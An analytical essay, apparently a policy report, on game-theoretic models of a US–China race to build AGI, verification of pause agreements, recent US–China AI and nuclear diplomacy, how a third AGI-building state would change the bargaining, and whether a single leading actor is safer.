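Equally capable states can keep a joint pause if both put C above 1.6. A wider gap in capability makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, because the laggard expects to lose unless it cuts corners. In the last row, if both governments put C at 2, the leader would pause and the laggard would race. Sharing the benefits of victory makes a joint pause easier to keep. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for equally capable states falls to a C of 0.8.

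A government that considers its rival's total victory as bad as a catastrophe has a C of 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that states concerned with survival think this way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a government would race against an equally matched rival unless racing carried about a 50% risk of catastrophe. If both states pause, it has an even chance of a safe victory. If it races while its rival pauses, it is nearly certain to win, but a 50% risk of catastrophe reduces its chance of a safe victory to about half. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about cooperation therefore depends on a race being much more dangerous than Roussel and colleagues assume.

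The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The model also assumes that a pause always ends with somebody building superintelligence safely, so it is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If careful development can fail too, the states have less to gain from such a pause and more to gain from not building superintelligence at all.

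Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from scientists, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Most of this evidence comes from the US and Britain, and little of it bears on what Trump or Xi Jinping believes.

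### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model begins when the race is already under way. Each of two states can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It works as intended with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

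Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because when V falls within it, states will deploy an AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

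With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, states deploy once V passes 1.25, though deployment isn't worthwhile for the two states together until V passes 6.25. Raising D to 100 raises the second threshold to 26.25 but leaves the first at 1.25, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone in this model. Giving the loser part of the prize does help. With D = 20, a 44% share would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together.

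This result depends on the assumption in Tan's model that if one state waits, its rival deploys with the same risk of catastrophe. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would avoid the catastrophe, and D would matter again.

### Why the models disagree

Tan contrasts his model with the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which applies before the race begins. Both models imply that a state may as well race if its rival is already racing, because the danger is the same whether or not it joins. They differ because Abraham and colleagues include the possibility that neither state races, and Tan leaves it out. Roussel and colleagues also include that possibility, but in their model joining a race can make it more dangerous.

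| Model | Does joining a rival's race add danger? | Can both states hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes, if c is larger than G |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if the state might otherwise have won safely | Yes, if both put C high enough |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No | Not once the race is under way, unless the loser gets a large share |
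| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Only if the state pushes the most advanced AI further ahead of safety research | Yes, if the danger is high enough |

A second project probably adds danger, because it can go wrong itself and because it pressures the first to skip precautions. The two models that leave out this danger are therefore somewhat too pessimistic. But even in Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states pause alone only at a C of about 9, so an agreement is much easier to justify than pausing alone in the hope that the rival will follow.

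All four models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, and Tan expects the cancellation in his model to hold with any number, but neither works out a game with more than two. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president plays a separate game against the other party every four years, and the winning move in that game may be bad for the country. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If one government were in a trust dilemma and the other in a prisoner's dilemma, they would not reach a stable agreement without penalties, even if the first were entirely sincere.

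### What each side would have to check

An agreement to hold back would require each government to check that the other has no secret data centre large enough to train a forbidden model, and that nobody is training one in the data centres it knows about. Each would also want to know whether the other's companies had already built a model stronger than any they had released.

Large data centres would be the easiest part of an agreement to verify. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous ones, which satellites can see without exposing anything a rival couldn't already observe. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add evidence. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

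Satellite images can't show what a data centre is calculating, however. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from most civilian AI, but companies already train the most advanced models to sell them. A forbidden model might look like a company's next product until someone tested it. Inspectors would therefore need access to the data centres or to reliable records of what the chips had done.

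Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how to steal a model or where the US runs its military AI. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military computing away from the largest training sites. They also think states would accept some leaks because they would value an agreement on superintelligence so highly.

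Inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose the US is 80% sure that China is holding back but has to be 87.5% sure, as in the harsher trust dilemma. Its inspectors would catch a secret project half the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. If they find nothing, American confidence rises to

(0.8 × 0.95)/(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88,

which is just enough. If they could catch only 40% of secret projects, it would rise to 86%, which is just too low.

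The speed of monitoring matters as well as its accuracy. Fudenberg and Koh think their model of pacing, in which two firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, might also apply to the US and China. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. With one set of their parameters, pacing is impossible if that rate is below 0.5, however good the monitoring is. At 0.6, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time in detecting cheating. At 0.9, it survives 0.61 units, and from 1 upwards it survives any delay. The units are arbitrary, but raising the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the two sides tolerate about seven times the delay.

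Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The US and China would have difficulty finding evaluators that both governments trusted.

Better monitoring can also make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can't restart once they have stopped, and suggest that the model may also describe rival states. If each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. But a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, so faster detection can make an early stop harder to sustain. A common date for stopping might remove some of this temptation.

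Tan sees a different problem. Reliable monitoring would reassure both states while neither was close to AGI, but once it showed that one was about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system rather than lose the race. He therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the benefits of AGI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

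The next agreement came under Trump. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

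*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

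On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks to have the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to give them a direct line for reporting serious incidents. He said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The talks were still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the exchange then took place or what it produced.

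*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that neither government promised to slow down. The announcements on AI set no limits on training and provide for no inspections or penalties. EconoTimes adds that public statements don't explain who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert.

The channel could still help to prevent a war. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating it as a deliberate strike. The channel would do little to expose cheating, since each side reports only what it chooses to. Exchanging test methods may matter more for restraint. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests and saw the same alarming results, their estimates of the danger might rise together, which most of the models require for restraint.

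### Mistrust, chips and politics

Sceptics argue that China would carry on while the US held back. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which plans to spend more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. This is a strong objection to the US stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement with inspections, which would also cover Alibaba.

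China has grounds for mistrust too. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give Beijing good reason to see an American project as a threat. By January 2026 Amodei was saying he would prefer everyone to slow down, but he added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh).

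Chip controls are a harder problem. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead, and China objected in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, widening the lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. But the controls also mean the US could offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections. It could stop the sales if China cheated, though it couldn't take back chips already delivered.

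American accusations that Chinese laboratories copy US models also complicate an agreement, since a government that suspects theft will be slow to let inspectors in. But theft also reduces the reward for racing. If China can copy an American AGI soon after the US builds it, the gap between A and B in the RAND model shrinks, and so does the temptation to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman add that China would be most tempted to attack a project that was too secure to steal from.

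The US president sets the policy, and a successor can reverse it. Trump has shown little interest in limits, but public opinion and part of the industry favour more caution. Fudenberg and Koh note that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development. Critics of a slowdown reply that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already leading.

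Chinese leaders have been more willing than Trump to talk about the dangers of AI. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and others joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in calling for red lines, including a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Concern about losing control therefore isn't confined to the West. But the scientists' support is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do, since acting on the same concern would require it to give up some of its companies' progress and admit foreign inspectors.

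## What changes when a third state can build AGI?

A third state able to build AGI would probably make a US–China agreement harder to reach and keep, mainly because any two of the three could combine against the other. Each government would have to plan for such an alliance as well as for each rival alone. How much harder depends on which state it is. An American ally would mostly complicate the bargaining, while a rival of both countries could limit how long any pause lasts.

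### What three can do that two cannot

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described in 1908 what becomes possible when a group of two grows to three. When two members quarrel, the third can mediate if it has no stake in the dispute. It can also profit from the quarrel, because both sides want its support. Simmel called such a party the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Or it can stir up the quarrel to gain power over both. In a group of three, unlike a pair, two members can also outnumber the other.

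A third state able to build AGI could supply inspectors if both Washington and Beijing trusted it. If it cared only about its own position, it could instead offer its chips and researchers to whichever side gave more in return, and a settlement between them would then leave it worse off. The same government might switch between these roles from one year to the next.

### Who joins whom?

Simmel didn't say which two of the three would combine. In the 1950s, the American sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict this from their relative strength alone. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists his assumptions and restates them mathematically. Caplow assumed that each member wants to control the others, and would rather control two than one. He also assumed that a stronger member controls a weaker one in the same coalition, and that allies add their strengths together.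 If the total exceeds the outsider's strength, both allies control the outsider.

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If B joins A, they control C together, but A controls B. If B joins C, B controls C and together they control A, so B wants C as its partner. A would accept either of the others. C will be the junior partner whichever it joins, so it has no preference. Caplow therefore predicts that C will form a coalition with either A or B. The table gives all his predictions, with A as the strongest member.

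| Strengths of A, B and C | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any pair |
| 3, 2, 2 | B and C |
| 2, 2, 1 | C with either A or B |
| 4, 3, 2 | C with either A or B |
| 3, 2, 1 | A with either B or C |
| 2, 1, 1 | A with either B or C |
| 4, 2, 1 | None |
| 3, 1, 1 | None |

Being the weakest of three can be an advantage. If A, B and C have strengths of 2, 2 and 1, or 4, 3 and 2, C belongs to every coalition that Caplow predicts, because A and B each want a partner they can dominate. So the US and China might both want a third AGI builder as an ally even if it was well behind them.

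Current shares of computing power suggest a different outcome. The US has 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, more than China and everyone else combined, so Caplow would predict no coalition. The US wouldn't need a partner, and the others would gain nothing by joining each other. Caplow adds that a weaker member could join the strongest only by offering it something else. With AGI, a weaker state might offer minerals or military bases in return for a share of the benefits.

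The assumption that states' strengths add up is doubtful for AI. Two countries can pool their chips, but two laboratories that are each a year behind don't become a leading laboratory by merging. A state can also block a project without being stronger than the project's owner. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading AI model, but a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

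### Two powers, many powers or three

Caplow's theory predicts who will join whom, but not whether they will fight. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about whether the world is more peaceful with two great powers or with several. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer argued that it is more peaceful with several. When there are only two, every dispute sets the same countries against each other and each comes to see the other as the enemy, whereas with more, an opponent on one issue is often an ally on another. A state with one rival can also direct all its military planning at that rival, while a state with two equal rivals can give each only half. Deutsch and Singer expected this division of attention to slow arms races.

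Deutsch and Singer made only a limited case for several powers. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Deutsch and Singer* (2008), they concede that in their model, systems with several powers also destroy themselves in the long run. They hoped that moving away from two powers would gain time to find a more dependable basis for world order.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the two-power view, pointed to the Cold War. The US and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the US did in 1956 when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal. Waltz agreed that more powers would divide each state's attention, but he thought this would lead to more miscalculation and so more war.

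In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman tested both views on data about the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He separated how power was distributed from how states grouped themselves into friends and enemies. When two hostile powers were much stronger than the rest, the wars that broke out tended to be smaller, as Waltz would expect. When states divided into two tight camps, there was more war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but apparently not in the nineteenth. These are only correlations, but if they hold, the safest arrangement has two dominant powers and many states on good terms with both.

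"Several" usually means four or five powers, and some scholars think three is a special case. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) builds on Randall Schweller's argument that three is the most dangerous number of powers. Three roughly equal powers watch each other as closely as two do. But if two become partners, the third has no one left to turn to, whereas in a world of five it might still find a partner. Any sign of friendship between two therefore threatens the third's survival.

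R. Harrison Wagner drew the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. If A conquers B, C will face an enemy twice its size. C should therefore always defend B, and A, knowing this, shouldn't attack. Schweller concludes that the three powers will fight, and Wagner that they won't, because they make different assumptions about what the bystander will do. The bystander helps the victim if it fears being next, and joins the attack if it expects a share of the spoils.

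Motin illustrates the choice with three powers that have 9, 6 and 3 points, and assumes that the stronger of two allies takes two-thirds of whatever they conquer together.

| Who attacks whom | A (starts with 9) | B (starts with 6) | C (starts with 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B attack C | 11 | 7 | – |
| A and C attack B | 13 | – | 5 |
| B and C attack A | – | 12 | 6 |

B and C both do best by attacking A, so Motin expects the two weaker powers to unite against the strongest. But their strengths of 6 and 3 add up to 9, which only equals A's. In Caplow's theory, B and C could then block A but not defeat it, and each would try to join A. The two theories make opposite predictions for the same three states. A one-point change in strength can also change Caplow's prediction, and nobody can measure the strength of an AI programme that precisely.

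Motin's evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from China in the third and sixth centuries AD. He finds that systems of three powers were more prone than others to wars involving most of the great powers. Schweller's case is 1936 to 1945, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the US as the three powers. Motin rejects it because he thinks France was as strong as Germany in 1940. That leaves three cases, none from the past 1,400 years and none with nuclear weapons, so the claim that three is the worst number is more a plausible theory than an established finding.

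Divided attention probably wouldn't slow an AGI race, because a laboratory that works faster gains on both rivals at once, whereas a missile aimed at one country isn't aimed at the other. Schweller's fear that two of the states will become partners applies better to AGI. If China and a third builder announced a joint project, American officials would probably become less willing to pause. The race models that compare two competitors with three leave out this effect because their competitors can't form coalitions.

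### Matching two rivals at once

Fear of a coalition also makes it harder to agree on limits. Two rivals can settle on equal forces, because each then matches the other. Suppose instead that three states have forces of x, y and z, and that each wants at least as much as the other two combined:

x ≥ y + z, y ≥ x + z, z ≥ x + y.

Adding the three conditions gives

x + y + z ≥ 2(x + y + z),

which is true only if all three have nothing. Equal forces can satisfy everyone only if each state accepts having half as much as its two rivals together.

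Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* uses nuclear weapons to show how arsenals could grow if each of three states tried to match the other two combined. In its example, China builds up to 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit that the US and Russia had accepted for themselves. The US would then need 3,100 to match both rivals. In response, Russia would need 4,650 and China 7,750, after which the US would have to build up again, to 12,400.

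This assumes that all three fear each other equally, which they don't. In an interview for *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), the retired Russian general Evgeny Buzhinsky says that Russia's weapons are there to deter the US, Britain and France, while China's are for the US and India. But removing the rivalry between Russia and China doesn't solve the problem. If Russia insists on matching the US, and the US insists on matching Russia and China together, both can be satisfied only if China has no weapons.

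Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* describes the resulting deadlock. Washington can't accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Moscow and Beijing won't accept limits that hold their combined total below that of the US, Britain and France. Brookings therefore recommends exchanging information about forces and plans instead of negotiating binding ceilings, so that governments at least don't arm against imagined threats.

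States could also aim for secure retaliation, which is less demanding than parity. The Hudson Institute uses an old American estimate that 400 surviving warheads would be enough to destroy an attacker's society. It supposes that an arsenal of 1,550 would leave 400 after a surprise attack by one equally armed rival. Retaliating would use up all 400 and leave none to deter a second rival, so a state with two rivals would need 800 survivors and an arsenal of about 3,100. If all three states had 3,100 and the same share survived an attack, each would have its 800. So all three can achieve secure retaliation at once, unlike parity, as long as no two of them attack together.

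American experts disagree about how large a nuclear force the United States needs in practice. Reif (2026), in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, writes that whether the current force is large enough depends on unresolved questions, including what China plans to build. *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, in The National Interest, opposes building more than Russia and China combined because the cost would weaken America's conventional forces.

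The effect of an agreement to limit AGI would depend a good deal on what it limits. If it capped each state's computing power at the same level, any two states could pool their chips and have twice as much as the third. A cap on model capability would be less vulnerable to this, since two models at the permitted level don't combine into one above it. Two partners could still run twice as many copies, but the third state might find that easier to tolerate than a joint project to train a stronger model. However, inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities.

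### The end of New START

The attempt to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows how a third power can complicate a two-sided agreement. The treaty, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and, as Averre notes, allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. It lapsed on 5 February 2026, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?* (2026). This left the two countries' strategic weapons without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years, as Messmer notes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026).

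President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing New START's limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. Two days after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the US and Russia talked.

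China had little reason to join. In June 2026, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* estimated that China had about 620 warheads. The US and Russia each had about 3,700 to 4,400 stockpiled, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. An equal limit at China's level would require each of them to scrap more than four-fifths of its stockpile, while a limit of 3,700 would let China expand its own nearly sixfold. SIPRI adds that even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country stockpiles now.

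The White House called for three-way negotiations on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026)). Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. On the morning of the meeting, Trump had said that China wanted the US to cut 2,000 weapons in return for halting its own build-up. One hopeful sign was that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the US and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

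China was one of several obstacles. The pandemic had stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. But wanting to include China gave the US a reason to decline a two-sided limit that Russia was offering to keep, and by December 2026 the US was negotiating with neither country. American officials could reply that a limit on two countries becomes less useful each year that a third keeps building. The US and China could face the same choice over AGI, if they have to decide whether to pause without a third builder or wait for one that may never agree.

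### The 1963 test ban

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union faced that choice over nuclear testing. They began negotiating without the others in Geneva in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. France, which wasn't in the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the US soon followed.

The hardest issue in the test ban talks was underground tests, which are difficult to tell from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the US wanted seven. In July the US, the UK and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban the rest. The treaty they signed on 5 August covers tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without sending in inspectors.

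Two of the three parties were close allies, so the bargain was less three-sided than it looks. Britain's main contribution was to press for a deal. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan repeatedly urged President Kennedy to keep negotiating when the talks stalled.

Neither France nor China would sign. Kennedy offered France technical help with its weapons programme if it joined, but President de Gaulle refused. Kennedy also told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop China from getting the bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wouldn't discuss it, although his relations with China were already bad. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

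The treaty lasted anyway, and it ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing. The three signatories could tolerate the French and Chinese tests because both programmes were far too small to threaten their lead. They had also given up relatively little, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and the US carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

One state outside a pause on AGI could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it started from behind. A forbidden training run would also be hard to detect, more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because outsiders may see the data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. Three governments might quickly agree to limit only what they can all observe, and later find that their agreement doesn't cover the dangerous training runs.

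### If the third builder is an ally of one side

China would be unlikely to treat an American ally as separate from the US in an agreement. Russia already takes this view of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* explains that Moscow regards the US, Britain and France as a de facto nuclear alliance and expects all three to be part of any new comprehensive agreement.

Suppose a US–China agreement allows each country 100 units of computing power for AI development, and then Britain becomes able to build AGI. If Britain gets 100 units of its own, the US and Britain together have 200 to China's 100. If the limit applies to each side instead, every unit Britain uses comes out of the American share. The US would then have to bargain with Britain before it could bargain with China, and American companies would presumably object to giving up capacity to British ones.

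Inspections would raise a similar problem. Buzhinsky complains that if Russia inspected Britain's few nuclear submarines, Britain might expect to inspect the entire Russian arsenal. China could likewise object to opening all its data centres to a country that had only one or two large ones. A joint American and British inspection team would avoid this, but Chinese inspectors would need access to both countries, because otherwise the US could move forbidden work to Britain.

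An ally that usually followed the US would add little risk of its own, and it might argue for restraint, as Macmillan did. An ally of China would create the same difficulties in reverse, and Washington would demand a joint limit on China and its ally.

### If it is a rival of both

No third state fits this description yet, but one that did could prevent a long pause. Suppose it is 18 months behind when the US and China pause development. At its usual pace, it will reach their level in 18 months. If half its speed came from copying the leaders, it will take 36 months. The US and China will then have to resume development, bring the third state into the agreement, or stop it by force or by cutting off its chips, even if both have kept their word.

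The two leading states could stop the newcomer most easily by acting together. Caplow's theory predicts that they won't. If the three states have strengths of 2, 2 and 1, the two equals don't unite, because each would rather have the weaker state as a junior partner. Khrushchev's refusal to act with Kennedy against China fits this pattern. But Caplow assumes that states care only about controlling each other. The US and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because their shared interest in having fewer nuclear states outweighed their rivalry, at least for that purpose. American and Chinese leaders would have a stronger reason to cooperate if they believed that any AGI might escape its makers' control than if they only wanted to keep their lead.

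The newcomer would also have considerable bargaining power. It could demand chips or a share of the benefits in return for stopping, and the closer it came to AGI, the more it could ask for. If the US and China agreed, other states would have a reason to start their own programmes.

### If it is a coalition of middle powers

Countries such as France, Germany, Japan and Canada might pool their chips and researchers to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing. Their coalition could then help enforce a US–China agreement by promising to side against whichever country cheated. If the US had a strength of 4, China 3 and the coalition 2, China and the coalition would outweigh a cheating US by 5 to 4, and the US and the coalition would outweigh a cheating China by 6 to 3.

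With today's distribution of computing power, the promise would be one-sided. Even a coalition of every country other than the US and China would have only 18% of the world's capacity, which could help the US overwhelm China but wouldn't be enough for China to match the US. Beijing would probably see the coalition as another American ally, especially if its members were in NATO or relied on the US for their defence.

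It might be more useful as a mediator. According to Wayman, states on good terms with both sides can offer a neutral meeting place, as France did for the US and North Vietnam in 1968, propose terms that neither side could accept from the other, and, very occasionally, decide the dispute with both sides' consent. A coalition with its own frontier laboratory could also provide inspectors who understood what they were looking at, which few neutral states could do now.

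The laboratory would make it harder for both sides to trust those inspectors. A builder that inspects its competitors may learn how to catch up with them, and it gains if they stay paused while it keeps building. The coalition could address this by accepting the same limits and inspections as everyone else.

The coalition would also need a way to make decisions. If every member had to consent before it trained a stronger model, it would probably be slow to race but might be equally slow to join a pause. If the members quarrelled, each could leave with a copy of the model's weights, so one additional builder might become several.

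## Is a single leading actor safer than two or three?

A single leader is probably safer than two or three evenly matched builders, as long as its lead is longer than the time it needs for safety work. But a lead gives rivals reasons to hurry, steal or attack, and it gives whoever runs the leading project power that nobody else can match. Most estimates from 2026 put the US between three and eight months ahead of China, but one of the more detailed plans for using a lead calls for one of at least a year.

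### The case for one leader

The race models disagree about whether two competitors are safer than three, but they agree that a single actor has less reason to rush. In Polborn's model, the pressure to loosen restrictions comes only from rivals, so a single actor doesn't face it. In Gan's, a lone laboratory hurries only because of its own impatience. A leader with rivals can also be safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes full precautions once its lead is larger than the enmity between the teams, at least when everyone's capability is public.

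Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a strategy on this idea in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, because he didn't think a start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or should control it. He argued that with a comfortable lead, the US could give up part of it to make the technology safe, and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for staying out of an arms race.

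A single project may also be easier to guard. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that one project has fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and better access to the government's own protection. But thieves would also try harder to steal from it. Forethought therefore expects merging projects to do more to keep AGI from terrorists and minor states than from China. The Manhattan Project was a single, heavily guarded programme, and spies still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

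In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a further reason for wanting one side to lead. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. He fears that AI could remove this check on their power, and that a dictatorship with the best AI could then dominate other countries. A balance between several AI powers wouldn't reassure him, because each could still repress its own people.

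In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and share the economic gains, and each would have to renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would later admit any country that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined. Amodei expects the advantages of membership to be hard to resist, because he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

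Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition might therefore look like a single actor to Beijing while containing many decision-makers, including several competing American companies.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US national project as a government-led race to build advanced AI and then take unilateral control of AI development worldwide. Taking control matters because a leader that doesn't stop the others will be alone only until they catch up. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt instead. They based their description on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing, and they admit that they may have misrepresented other people's plans.

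The forecasters at the AI Futures Project call a similar strategy "Plan B". In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh explains that the US would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AGI it could still control, and then use the lead to have that AGI do alignment research. Marsh considers this much more dangerous than an agreement with China to slow down (Plan A), but safer than leaving companies to race each other with little oversight (Plans C and D).

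### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and needs twelve months of safety work before it can safely continue development. If it pauses to do this work, a rival that keeps its usual pace will catch up after three months. The leader can then resume development with a quarter of the safety work done, or finish the work and lose the race because the rival will be nine months ahead.

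In general, a leader that stops completely can afford to wait

L/v months,

where L is its lead in months and v is the rival's speed as a fraction of its usual speed. If half the rival's speed came from copying the leader, v drops to a half and a three-month lead lasts six months. It would last twelve only if the rival slowed to a quarter of its usual speed.

The leader could also try to shorten the wait. If it could do nine months of the work in advance on weaker models, the remaining three months would just fit within its lead. If AI made safety research four times faster, as Plan B aims for, twelve months of work would take three months. But the leader would then be relying on systems whose alignment was in doubt.

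The leader could also lengthen its lead first. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could let the leader pull further ahead. If the leader moved twice as fast as its rival, its lead would grow from three months to twelve in nine months. But in those nine months it would make as much progress as it used to make in eighteen, which might take it well past the point where it needed to stop.

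A company also can't easily use its country's lead to slow down. Anthropic can't use America's lead over China to pause for three months if OpenAI would overtake it within weeks. The American companies would have to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. This is the best argument for a national project, or at least for regulation that covers all the companies.

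The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If the US believes its lead is between three and twelve months, it can be confident of only three. If a rival steals the leader's model weights, most of the lead disappears at once, perhaps without the leader noticing.

### How the US tries to keep its lead

The US tries to stay ahead of China mainly by restricting its access to chips, but it has since loosened those restrictions. It began imposing broad controls in October 2022 and relaxed them in January 2026, a change described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials previously refused, by default, to license sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. They now consider each application separately if the seller meets strict conditions, including certifying that there is enough supply in the US.

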